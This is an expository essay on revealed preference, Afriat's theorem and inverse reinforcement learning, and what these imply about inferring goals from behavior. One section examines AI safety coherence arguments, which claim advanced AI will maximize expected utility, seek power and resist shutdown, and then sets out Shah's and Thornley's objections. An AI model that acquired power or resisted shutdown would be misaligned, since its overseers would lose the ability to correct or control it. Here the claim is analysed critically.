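# What Economic Rationalizability Results Imply About Inferring Goals from Observed Behavior

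## What does it mean to rationalize choices with a utility function?

In economics, rationalizing someone's choices means finding a utility function under which each choice was the best one available. A utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for the options the person ranks higher. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how much an observer can learn about such functions from purchases alone. Around 2000, computer scientists began studying a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which involves inferring a goal that would explain a record of someone's actions.

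### A small data set

Suppose a shopper stops at a fruit stand on three days, and an observer writes down what was on offer and what the shopper took.

| Day | On offer | Taken |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | apple, banana | apple |
| Tuesday | banana, orange | banana |
| Wednesday | apple, banana, orange | apple |

Each set of options is a menu, and the fruit taken from it is the choice. A preference is a ranking that covers every pair of options and is transitive, so a person who ranks apples above bananas and bananas above oranges also ranks apples above oranges. A utility function gives each option a number that matches the ranking, say 3 for the apple, 2 for the banana and 1 for the orange. These numbers rationalize the table because every day the shopper took the fruit with the highest number on the menu.

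On a fourth day, Thursday, the stand has an apple and an orange, and the shopper takes the orange. On Wednesday the shopper took the apple when an orange was also available. A function that fits both days must give the two fruits equal utility, and the choices on Monday and Tuesday then force the banana to have the same utility. So the only kind of utility function that fits all four days rates everything equally. It would also fit any other record, since every choice is a best choice when all the options tie.

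Economists restrict which utility functions are allowed, because a constant function would rationalize any choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, which applies the economic theory to radars and other sensors, excludes the constant function by requiring that more of any good always raise utility. In the fruit stand example, if we assume only that the shopper is never indifferent between two fruits, no utility function rationalizes the four days of choices.

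Game theorists use "rationalizable" in a different sense, to describe a strategy rather than a data set. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could sensibly choose it after thinking through what other rational players might do, given that those players reason the same way about everyone else.

### Samuelson's program

William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and other economists made utility central to economics in the 1870s. They thought of it as a quantity of felt pleasure, which nobody could observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes how economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up the quantity and kept only the ranking (ordinal utility), which was still in the consumer's mind.

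As a young economist at Harvard, Paul Samuelson thought utility theory was in danger of becoming empty. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he recalled that economists of the Austrian school would insist that people maximize their utility. Asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it gave them the most satisfaction. This argument reduces to "people do what they do" once utility is removed from it.

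In 1938 Samuelson proposed starting with prices and quantities bought, which anyone can record, and asking which purchases would contradict the hypothesis that a shopper maximizes utility. Two shopping trips can be enough. Suppose that in the first week apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and a shopper buys one apple and four bananas for $9. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four apples and one banana, again for $9. At the first week's prices the second basket would have cost $6, leaving $3 for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the first basket must therefore have the higher utility. But at the second week's prices the first basket would also have cost $6, so by the same reasoning the second basket must have the higher utility, and no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

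Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictory pairs of this sort. He suspected that also ruling out longer cycles, in which basket A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, would yield everything the older utility theory implied about demand, but he could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. Sydney Afriat later found an exact test of whether a utility function can rationalize a given finite list of purchases, now known as the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

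Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the account, common in textbook histories, that the young Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility altogether. Moscati examines Samuelson's doctoral work from 1936 to 1940 and finds that, after some early wavering, he settled on advocating ordinal utility around mid-1938. That fits the Nobel lecture, where Samuelson said his concern from the beginning was to find which refutable hypotheses about prices and quantities follow from the assumption that consumers maximize. One can require a theory of utility to have observable consequences without believing that utility is nothing but those consequences.

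### Testability, identification and interpretation

A utility function that fits a record of choices invites three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Testability concerns whether any utility function of the stated kind fits the data, and whether some possible data would have ruled all of them out. At the fruit stand, the shopper's choice of an orange on Thursday ruled them all out. The choices on Monday and Tuesday alone could not have done this. Neither day's menu offered both apples and oranges, so some ranking of the three fruits would have fit whatever the shopper took.

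The hypothesis that an agent maximizes something can also have consequences that are not obvious. Samuelson gives the example of a profit-maximizing firm that buys many inputs. If a rise in the price of fertilizer always leads the firm to buy more caviar, then a rise in the price of caviar must lead it to buy more fertilizer. He could predict this without ever observing how the firm responds to caviar prices. He thought neither side in the long debate over whether corporations maximize profits had asked what observable difference the answer should make.

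Identification is the question of how many utility functions fit the data. If the observer had come only on Wednesday, the data would show that the apple ranks first but not how the other two fruits rank. The choices on Monday and Tuesday settle the order but not the utility values, since 100, 7 and 0 fit as well as 3, 2 and 1. Explanations that predict exactly the same data in the observed setting are observationally equivalent, and more data from that setting will never distinguish them. Krishnamurthy therefore considers a single best estimate of a utility function useless, and instead computes the whole set of functions that rationalize the data and uses that set to make predictions.

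In the most favorable case, exactly one preference ordering accounts for a person's choices. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that this happens when the person's choices from the available menus meet all the standard consistency conditions, which they describe as demanding.

Interpreting a utility function that fits an agent's choices means deciding whether it is the agent's actual goal or only a compact summary of its behavior. Neither passing a consistency test nor narrowing the candidates to one function settles this. Samuelson gives the example of a falling apple, which accelerates at a constant rate or, equivalently, follows the path that minimizes a certain integral. Physicists find the second description useful without concluding that the apple deliberates. Similarly, light travels between two points by the quickest route. This principle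 is better than the schoolbook rule of equal angles for mirrors because it also covers the bending of light in water. So a description in terms of maximizing or minimizing can be compact and predict new cases correctly even when no purpose is involved.

### Two readings of preference

On the behaviorist reading, a preference is only a way of describing choices. Its best-known recent defenders are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who published "The Case for Mindless Economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List find three claims in that paper: only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. On this view, whether the fruit shopper "really" likes apples best, beyond choosing them, is not a question for economics.

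Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mentalist reading, on which preferences are real states that cause behavior, and choices are evidence of those states. Their main objection to Gul and Pesendorfer is that the two confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists use pots and broken tools as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence and still hold, as the term "revealed preference" suggests, that the choices are evidence of something else.

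Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally accept that people have preferences and beliefs, because the best theories of economic decision-making require something that plays those roles, just as physicists accept electrons because their best theories require them. The argument is weaker than this comparison suggests. The motion of Samuelson's falling apple can be explained equally well by a theory in which some quantity is minimized and by one in which nothing is. So a successful theory can include a maximized or minimized quantity even if no one is pursuing it. Dietrich and List therefore need the further premise that whatever plays the role of preferences motivates the agent, which is part of what they take a preference to be.

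Dietrich and List make a stronger case with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices, for the same reason that none explained the shopper's choices on Wednesday and Thursday. But the guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences that depend on both the apple and the situation. All three explanations fit the two choices, but Dietrich and List argue that they may lead to different predictions about what the guest would report if asked, and about what the guest would do in situations nobody has yet observed.

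A behaviorist can accept some of this, because what the guest does elsewhere is also a choice, and Gul and Pesendorfer have no objection to considering more choices. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* goes further. It argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between circumstances and actions, then a hypothesis about mental states amounts to a hypothesis about which inputs lead to which outputs, and no sharp line separates behaviorists from mentalists. On the other side, the economist Schipper argues that standard economics grounded only in choice is incomplete, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. The two camps still disagree about hypotheses that match on every choice the agent could ever face. A behaviorist thinks there is nothing further to be right or wrong about, while a mentalist would look for other evidence.

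### Choices with consequences

Most behavior affects later options, unlike taking an apple on Monday, which does not change what the stand offers on Tuesday. Economists and computer scientists both model such behavior with the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents as the common framework of the two fields.

Take a gardener with one tree that bears one fruit at a time. The state is the condition of the fruit, unripe or ripe. The actions are to pick or to wait. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, depending on the current state and action: if the gardener waits, an unripe fruit has an even chance of being ripe next week, and a ripe one stays ripe. If the gardener picks, a new unripe fruit takes its place. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, here 4 for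 picking a ripe fruit, 1 for picking an unripe one and 0 for waiting. The discount factor, written β, lies between 0 and 1 and says how much a reward loses by coming a week later. The model has the gardener maximize the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action in week t.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. With the discount factor β at 0.9 and an unripe fruit on the tree, waiting for ripeness is worth about 12.4 and picking every week is worth 10, so the gardener should wait. With β at 0.5, waiting is worth 1.6 and picking every week is worth 2, so a gardener with the same rewards should pick the fruit green. Someone who sees green fruit in the basket cannot tell from that alone whether the gardener likes green fruit or is impatient.

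Rawat and Rust note that the best policy in such a model normally assigns one action to each state, while recorded behavior looks random. Economists usually reconcile the two by assuming that the person sees something the observer does not.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a good policy under a given reward function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem: given an agent's behavior and a model of its environment, find the reward function that the agent is optimizing. Suppose an observer knows that the gardener waits for ripeness, knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor of 0.9, and assumes that waiting has zero reward. Let a be the reward for picking an unripe fruit and b the reward for picking a ripe one. Under the gardener's policy, a tree with an unripe fruit has a value of about 3.1b. Picking early would give the gardener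 a immediately and the same tree a week later, with its value discounted by a factor of 0.9. Waiting is therefore optimal when a is at most about 0.31b, and picking the ripe fruit is optimal as long as b is not negative. The pairs (a, b) = (1, 4), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all satisfy these conditions, and the last is the constant function again. Krishnamurthy describes the classical problem in the same form, where a known optimal policy yields a finite list of linear inequalities that the unknown costs must satisfy.

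An observer who only wanted to copy the gardener could learn the policy directly, without assuming that it is optimal for anything. Observers infer a reward function so that they can use it in situations outside the record. A reward function is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard to write down for cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust report that the largest published application they know of, in Google Maps, estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

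Economists often estimate preferences to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data reveal hardly anything about what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to compute the effects of other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on gasoline left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Forecasts like this depend on identification. If two sets of preferences fit the old purchases equally well but imply different responses to the new tax, we cannot tell from the purchases which forecast to believe.

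A reward model, usually a neural network, applies the idea to an AI system's outputs by giving each one a score. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons, such as which of two answers a person preferred, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

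## Can any behavior at all be explained by some goal?

Some goal can explain any behavior if nothing limits what the goal may be. The constant utility function from the fruit stand fits every record of choices, but an observer can exclude it by forbidding ties. Several other constructions still fit perfectly under that rule because someone wrote them after looking at the behavior.

### Four trivial rationalizations

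The constant function can also explain any behavior over time. If every action in every state has the same reward, a gardener acts optimally whether they wait for the fruit to ripen before picking it or let it rot on the tree.

The observed behavior is strictly best if the reward is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other action. For the patient gardener, this means 1 for waiting beside an unripe fruit, 1 for picking a ripe one and 0 otherwise. The gardener's policy earns 1 every week, which adds up to 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. No policy can earn more, and any departure from this one earns less. The same method works for a gardener who picks every unripe fruit and never touches a ripe one.

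Real records are messier. Suppose the gardener picks an unripe fruit 20 percent of the time and a ripe one 90 percent of the time. Economists represent what the gardener sees and the observer does not as a random amount added to each action's value. Under a standard assumption about the distribution of these amounts, the probability of each action follows the softmax rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

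Here Q(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and σ measures the size of the random amounts. Better actions are more likely, and as σ shrinks the best one becomes nearly certain. The value of a state is V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ). Rawat and Rust show that machine learning researchers derived the same formulas differently, by adding to the reward a bonus for acting unpredictably.

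With σ set to 1, an observer can always choose the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed policy. Three lines show that it fits:

1. Suppose V(s) = 0 in every state. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + β · 0 = log π(a|s).
2. This gives V(s) = log Σ_b exp(log π(b|s)) = log Σ_b π(b|s) = log 1 = 0, as supposed.
3. The softmax rule therefore assigns action a the probability exp(log π(a|s)) / 1 = π(a|s).

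This is the only solution to the equations for V. The construction needs a fully mixed policy, one that gives every action a positive probability, because zero has no logarithm. For the gardener, the rewards are about −1.61 for picking an unripe fruit, −0.22 for waiting beside it, −0.11 for picking a ripe fruit and −2.30 for leaving it. These rewards reproduce the 20 and 90 percent picking probabilities exactly.

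They are useless for forecasting. Nothing in the three lines depends on the transition probabilities, so the log-policy reward implies the same behavior in every environment. If a blight stopped the fruit from ripening, the reward would still imply that the gardener waits four weeks out of five, but a gardener who had been waiting for ripe fruit would have no reason to keep waiting. Rawat and Rust make the general point that the log-policy reward differs from the true reward by a term built from the values of the states (a case of potential shaping), and that rewards that differ in this way can imply different behavior once the environment changes.

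Which rewards are trivial depends on the choice rule. Under softmax, a constant reward no longer fits all behavior. It implies that the gardener picks half the time whatever the state of the fruit, which contradicts the record. An observer who can also choose how the agent turns rewards into actions has even more freedom to fit the behavior.

The gardener might also act on something the state leaves out, such as picking every second week regardless of ripeness. No reward on states and actions can make that the only optimal policy, because the rule requires different actions in the same state in different weeks. A utility function over whole histories can, by assigning 1 to every history in which all the gardener's actions follow the rule and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from a group that studies the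 future of AI, similarly says of a single record that the agent could have a utility function that rates what happened above any alternative.

Utility over histories also fixes a flaw in the reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the gardener sells the tree as soon as a fruit ripens, and the sale ends the record. Selling earns 1, with nothing afterward. Picking the ripe fruit instead earns 0 that week but starts a new one growing, and the gardener then earns 1 for each week of waiting. Repeating this can earn about 6.2, so selling is a mistake under the reward that was meant to reproduce it. Utility over histories avoids this problem because one departure from the rule brings it to 0 for good.

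### A cycle turned into a ranking

Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we rule out ties, no utility function over A, B and C can explain these choices, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how to find a ranking anyway. The observer counts A as two outcomes, depending on what else was available:

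| Menu | Outcomes and their utilities | Taken |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A when B was available (4), B (3) | A |
| B, C | B (3), C (2) | B |
| A, C | A when C was available (1), C (2) | C |

On each menu the agent now takes the outcome with the higher number. The same method works for any choices. If the observer labels every option with the whole menu it came from, no outcome appears on two menus, and a chain such as "A over B, B over C" can't form. Transitivity therefore still holds, but it doesn't rule out any choices.

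A ranking built this way doesn't predict choices from new sets of options. For example, it can't predict what the agent would take from A, B and C together, because "A when both B and C were available" is yet another outcome, and the observer hasn't assigned it a number. The fruit shopper's orange on Thursday is just as easy to explain away, since the observer can describe the outcome as "an orange when the only alternative was an apple" or "an orange on a Thursday".

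### What may count as a separate outcome?

Sometimes splitting an outcome is clearly right, as with Sen's polite dinner guest. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but switches to steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs. The diner does not want frogs' legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a steak well, so the longer menu is evidence of the steak's quality.

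Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from cases like these that the idea of choices being consistent or inconsistent with each other, taken by themselves, is "essentially confused". Statements such as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" can contradict each other, but ordering chicken from one menu and steak from another is contradictory only given some claim about what the diner wants. To judge whether choices are consistent, one has to refer to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen also extended Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen's version does not require a society's choices to be internally consistent.

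Sen's argument is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer goals from behavior, because we can't use a consistency test to find out whether an agent has a goal without first assuming something about that goal.

But the assumption can be modest. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer Sen by making the norm part of the theory. The observer specifies which options the norm forbids on each menu, and the agent must take the best of the rest. If politeness forbids taking the largest apple, a guest who ranks large above medium above small will take the medium apple from all three and the small one when only the medium and small are available, as Sen described. A guest who took the small apple when all three were available would contradict this norm combined with this ranking. The hypothesis remains testable because the observer has to state the norm for every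 menu at once and cannot invent a new one for each choice.

The philosopher John Broome looked for a general rule. In his best-known example, which Filipović retells, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. His choices form a cycle, but his explanation makes sense because "staying home" covers two different things. It is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome.

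Herb, by comparison, is an investor whose only objective is a high return. He picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. He explains that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If Maurice may split his outcomes according to the available alternative, it is hard to see why Herb may not. If everyone may, transitivity does not rule out any pattern of choices.

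Broome's answer is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts as such a difference because it makes staying home worse. The presence of Volkswagen on the menu does not change Fiat's returns, so Herb faces only one Fiat outcome and his preferences really do form a cycle. Broome saw that applying this rule requires judging that some differences do not justify a preference, and that consistency alone cannot supply that judgment. The rule therefore conflicts with a view, going back to David Hume, that reason can criticize only the fit among a person's preferences, never a single preference.

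Filipović thinks the rule is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains because at home he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It seems that we have to decide whether his preference is reasonable before we can say whether feeling silly justifies the split, but the rule was supposed to tell us whether the preference is reasonable. If the feeling does count, Herb can ask why his hatred should not.

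Two other proposals try to stay closer to what the agent cares about:

- James Dreier would ask Maurice about choices that nobody can face, such as staying home as it is when Rome is the alternative, against mountaineering. If his answers to such questions fit a ranking together with his real choices, he is consistent. Filipović objects that Herb can supply suitable answers too. An observer has a further difficulty, since these preferences can never show up in behavior and only the agent's reports can reveal them.
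- A more recent proposal, by Mamou, is that decision theory takes for granted a description already containing everything relevant to the agent, so nobody gets to add details later. But Herb does care which other shares were on offer, and a complete description of his concerns would say so.

Filipović concludes that rules drawn from the agent's own concerns allow too much, while rules imposed from outside require a separate theory of which concerns count. He suggests giving up the fine splitting and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains.

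Much of this debate is about whether Maurice and Herb are rational, but an observer who only wants to predict their choices doesn't need to settle that. The observer needs a description that applies to cases outside the original record. If Maurice is avoiding cowardice, he should also be reluctant to stay home when the alternative is white-water rafting, and happy to stay home when it is a trip to Vienna. Observing him in those cases could show that his explanation is false. "Fiat is worse when Volkswagen is available" applies to only one pair of shares, so it can't be used to predict choices between other pairs.

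### The dispute over coherence arguments

Writers on AI safety have used consistency conditions more ambitiously, to argue that advanced AI systems will behave as if they had goals. The argument depends on the concepts of expected utility and domination. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

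An agent with cyclic preferences seems bound to choose dominated strategies. Suppose it holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the improvement. It pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It now holds A again but has three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that AI safety writers build on such cases:

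1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So such systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

The writers then usually add that such a system will probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown.

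#### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes that last addition. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so a system that maximizes some utility function is not necessarily goal-directed. Shah supports the first claim with utility functions over histories. He gives the example of a robot that twitches at random. Whatever movements it makes, some utility function gives them the top score. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, some utility function makes breaking down at that moment optimal too. Yet nobody would expect the robot to seize resources or protect itself.

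The money pump argument has the same weakness. An agent that completes a cycle of trades and loses three cents has made a mistake only if it cares about what it ends up holding. If its utility depends on the whole history, it may value the trades themselves enough to give up three cents for them.

Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is technically sound but overlooks a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim than the one Shah attacks. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and she argues that coherence arguments point to a pressure toward such behavior. AI Impacts similarly holds that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, but that systems that become more coherent might still become more goal-directed.

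Other defenders say that utility over histories is irrelevant because developers train AI systems by grading results. A system that ran in circles would score badly, so training would remove that tendency. Some propose considering only utility functions that depend on the state of the world and not on the actions that led to it. These are reasonable premises about how people build AI systems, but they are additional premises, which Shah says the argument needs. He thinks it likely that people will build goal-directed systems, and denies only that a theorem about consistency shows it. A claim about pressure, such as Grace's, has to rest on evidence about how systems change during training, and the construction with histories neither supports nor refutes it.

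#### Thornley's denial

Thornley, a philosopher, rejects the first premise. He reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found that none of them proves what the premise requires.

In the best-known theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. *Independence* requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. *Continuity* rules out outcomes so good or so bad that nothing could outweigh a chance of them, however small. Dominated strategies don't appear in this theorem or in the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.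 Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses from bets, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on completeness because an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be an expected utility maximizer, and because Johan Gustafsson's money pump arguments for the other axioms, the most careful available, assume completeness.

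An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

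A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the egg's owner the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The owner has no preference against either swap, but accepting both loses a dollar. The owner can avoid this loss by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. Having given up the egg, the owner then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. An agent without that foresight may find that every remaining option is worse than something it refused. Thornley would blame the resulting loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

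A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* says the title is plainly wrong, since the theorems exist, and asks for a more convincing case against completeness and against other ways of showing that an agent can be exploited. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Some people use the term for any result that derives an orderly representation from conditions an agent would be foolish to violate, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem easily qualifies under that definition. The substantive issue is whether an agent with preferential gaps must sometimes lose out. Thornley's policy is a counterexample to the claim that it must, and the commenter does not answer it.

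Shah says that every agent maximizes some utility function, while Thornley says that some capable agents maximize none. These claims can seem to conflict because Shah and Thornley hold different things fixed. Thornley starts with preferences over a given list of gambles and asks whether a utility function over that list can represent them. Shah starts with behavior and lets the observer choose the list. The owner of the album illustrates both approaches. Someone who had never owned the egg might take either the album or the egg minus a dollar, while the former owner of the egg always keeps the album. A utility function over histories of trades can capture this difference, but one over the objects alone can't.

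### Restrictions that give the hypothesis content

To make the hypothesis testable, the observer must limit the allowed explanations before seeing the data. For simple choices, it is enough to fix a list of outcomes that recur on different menus and to limit ties. No utility function can then explain the choices of the agent that cycles among A, B and C.

Conditions weaker than the usual axioms can still rule out some behavior. Arif Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, defines choices as rational if a sequence of decisions never leads the agent to an outcome that it would not have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes of the sequence. Suppose the cycling agent would take only A from A, B and C together. If it chooses between A and B, and then between the winner and C, it takes A, trades it for C and so violates the condition. If it had been willing to take any of the three from the full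 menu, ending with C would not have been a violation. Ahmed's condition therefore permits patterns that the usual axioms forbid. It does require C to be the same outcome whether the agent reaches it in one step or two.

For behavior over time, the observer must fix the choice rule, the discount factor and what the agent believes about the environment. Even then, the reward function has more free numbers than the behavior can determine. The gardener's policy consists of two numbers, the chances of picking an unripe fruit and a ripe one, while the reward function has four. Rawat and Rust describe two common remedies, which serve different purposes.

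One remedy is to assume the reward for a particular action in each state, such as 0 for waiting. This leaves two unknown rewards to infer from two observed probabilities, and every fully mixed policy fits exactly one pair of rewards. The observer gets a single answer, but no such policy could show that the model is wrong. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If waiting is actually tedious, the model will still match the observed behavior perfectly but may give bad forecasts.

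The other remedy is to use fewer unknown rewards than the policy has numbers. If waiting still has a reward of 0 and picking has the same reward whether or not the fruit is ripe, a tree with a ripe fruit is worth no more than a tree with an unripe one. The gardener then has nothing to wait for and should pick equally often in both states. In the record, the gardener picks 20 percent of the time in one state and 90 percent in the other, so no value of the single unknown reward can fit it. The record contradicts the combination of assumptions, which includes the softmax rule and the gardener's supposed beliefs about ripening. The same numbers could come from someone who does not maximize anything, although the natural conclusion is that the gardener cares about ripeness.

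## When can data refute utility maximization?

Purchases can contradict utility maximization because economists settle three things before looking at the data. They fix the list of goods, so nobody can later treat Monday's banana and Thursday's banana as different goods. They record prices and spending, so they know which other baskets the shopper could have afforded. And they assume that utility rises with the quantity of each good, which rules out a constant utility function.

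An observer who drops any of these assumptions can infer the wrong preferences or learn nothing. If the observer did not know that bananas had sold out, the shopper's failure to buy them would look like a preference for apples. Krishnamurthy points out that with only one good for sale, every increasing utility function rationalizes whatever the shopper does, because the best plan is always to spend the whole budget on it.

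The assumption about quantity also depends on leftover money being worth something. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give an example where it isn't. One week an apple costs $3 and a banana $2, and the shopper buys an apple. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys a banana. Both times the other fruit was a dollar cheaper. These choices are consistent with utility maximization if the shopper likes the two fruits equally and the stand sells only whole fruit, because the dollar saved would buy nothing there. They become inconsistent with it if the shopper can spend that dollar on something else of value.

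### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Suppose a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 bananas when apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, and later buys 4 apples and 2 bananas when apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1. The shopper spends $10 each time, but the other basket would have cost only $8. These purchases are a contradictory pair of the kind Samuelson described, so no increasing utility function fits both.

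The general definitions follow the same reasoning. A basket is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* so if the other cost less. A basket is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. Economists use three conditions on these comparisons:

- The weak axiom (WARP) forbids two baskets from each being directly revealed preferred to the other if at least one of the comparisons is strict.
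- The strong axiom (SARP) forbids every cycle of direct comparisons among different baskets, even if all the baskets in each comparison cost the same.
- The generalized axiom (GARP) forbids cycles of any length that contain a strict comparison.

The generalized axiom (GARP) allows a shopper to be indifferent between baskets, while the strong axiom describes shoppers who have a single best basket on every budget. Suppose both fruits cost $1, and a shopper with $8 buys (6, 2) one week and (2, 6) the next. These choices violate the strong axiom but satisfy GARP, because the shopper may like the two baskets equally. According to *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006), Hal Varian introduced GARP in 1982 as a variation on the strong axiom that allows for such indifference.

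With two goods it is enough to compare purchases in pairs, because WARP and GARP are then equivalent. With three goods, a record can pass every pairwise check and still contain a contradiction. Here a shopper has $2 each week:

| Week | Apple | Banana | Orange | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | one apple |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | one banana |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | one orange |

In week 1 the shopper could have afforded two bananas, so an apple must have more utility than a banana. In week 2 the shopper could have afforded two oranges, so a banana must have more utility than an orange. In week 3 the shopper could have afforded two apples, so an orange must have more utility than an apple. No two weeks conflict by themselves. For instance, when the shopper bought the banana, an apple was too expensive, so we can't infer from that purchase how bananas compare with apples.

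### Afriat's theorem

A utility maximizer obviously satisfies GARP. Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds, so GARP captures everything that utility maximization implies about a finite list of purchases. Let pₜ be the prices in week t and xₜ the basket bought, and write pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. The following statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference that always has a better basket near any given one ("locally non-satiated") rationalizes the purchases.
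2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ greater than zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of weeks s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A utility function is concave if a mixture of two baskets always has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. In Afriat's inequalities (the third statement), uₜ is the utility of the basket bought in week t, λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar that week, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket xₛ would have cost that week. So the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most the utility of the extra money.

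Maximization implies GARP because a forbidden cycle would require U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … > U(x₁), and no number is greater than itself.

Getting from GARP to the inequalities is the hard part. Krishnamurthy gives a short version for records in which no two baskets cost exactly the same in any week:

1. In some week, every other basket would have cost more than the one the shopper bought. If there were no such week, one could step from each week's basket to a cheaper one, then from that basket's own week to another, and eventually return to an earlier basket. That would be a forbidden cycle.
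2. Set that week aside and suppose we already have numbers that work for the remaining weeks.
3. Add the week back. Choose its u low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above. Then choose its λ large enough to satisfy the others, which is possible because λ multiplies a positive extra cost in each of them.

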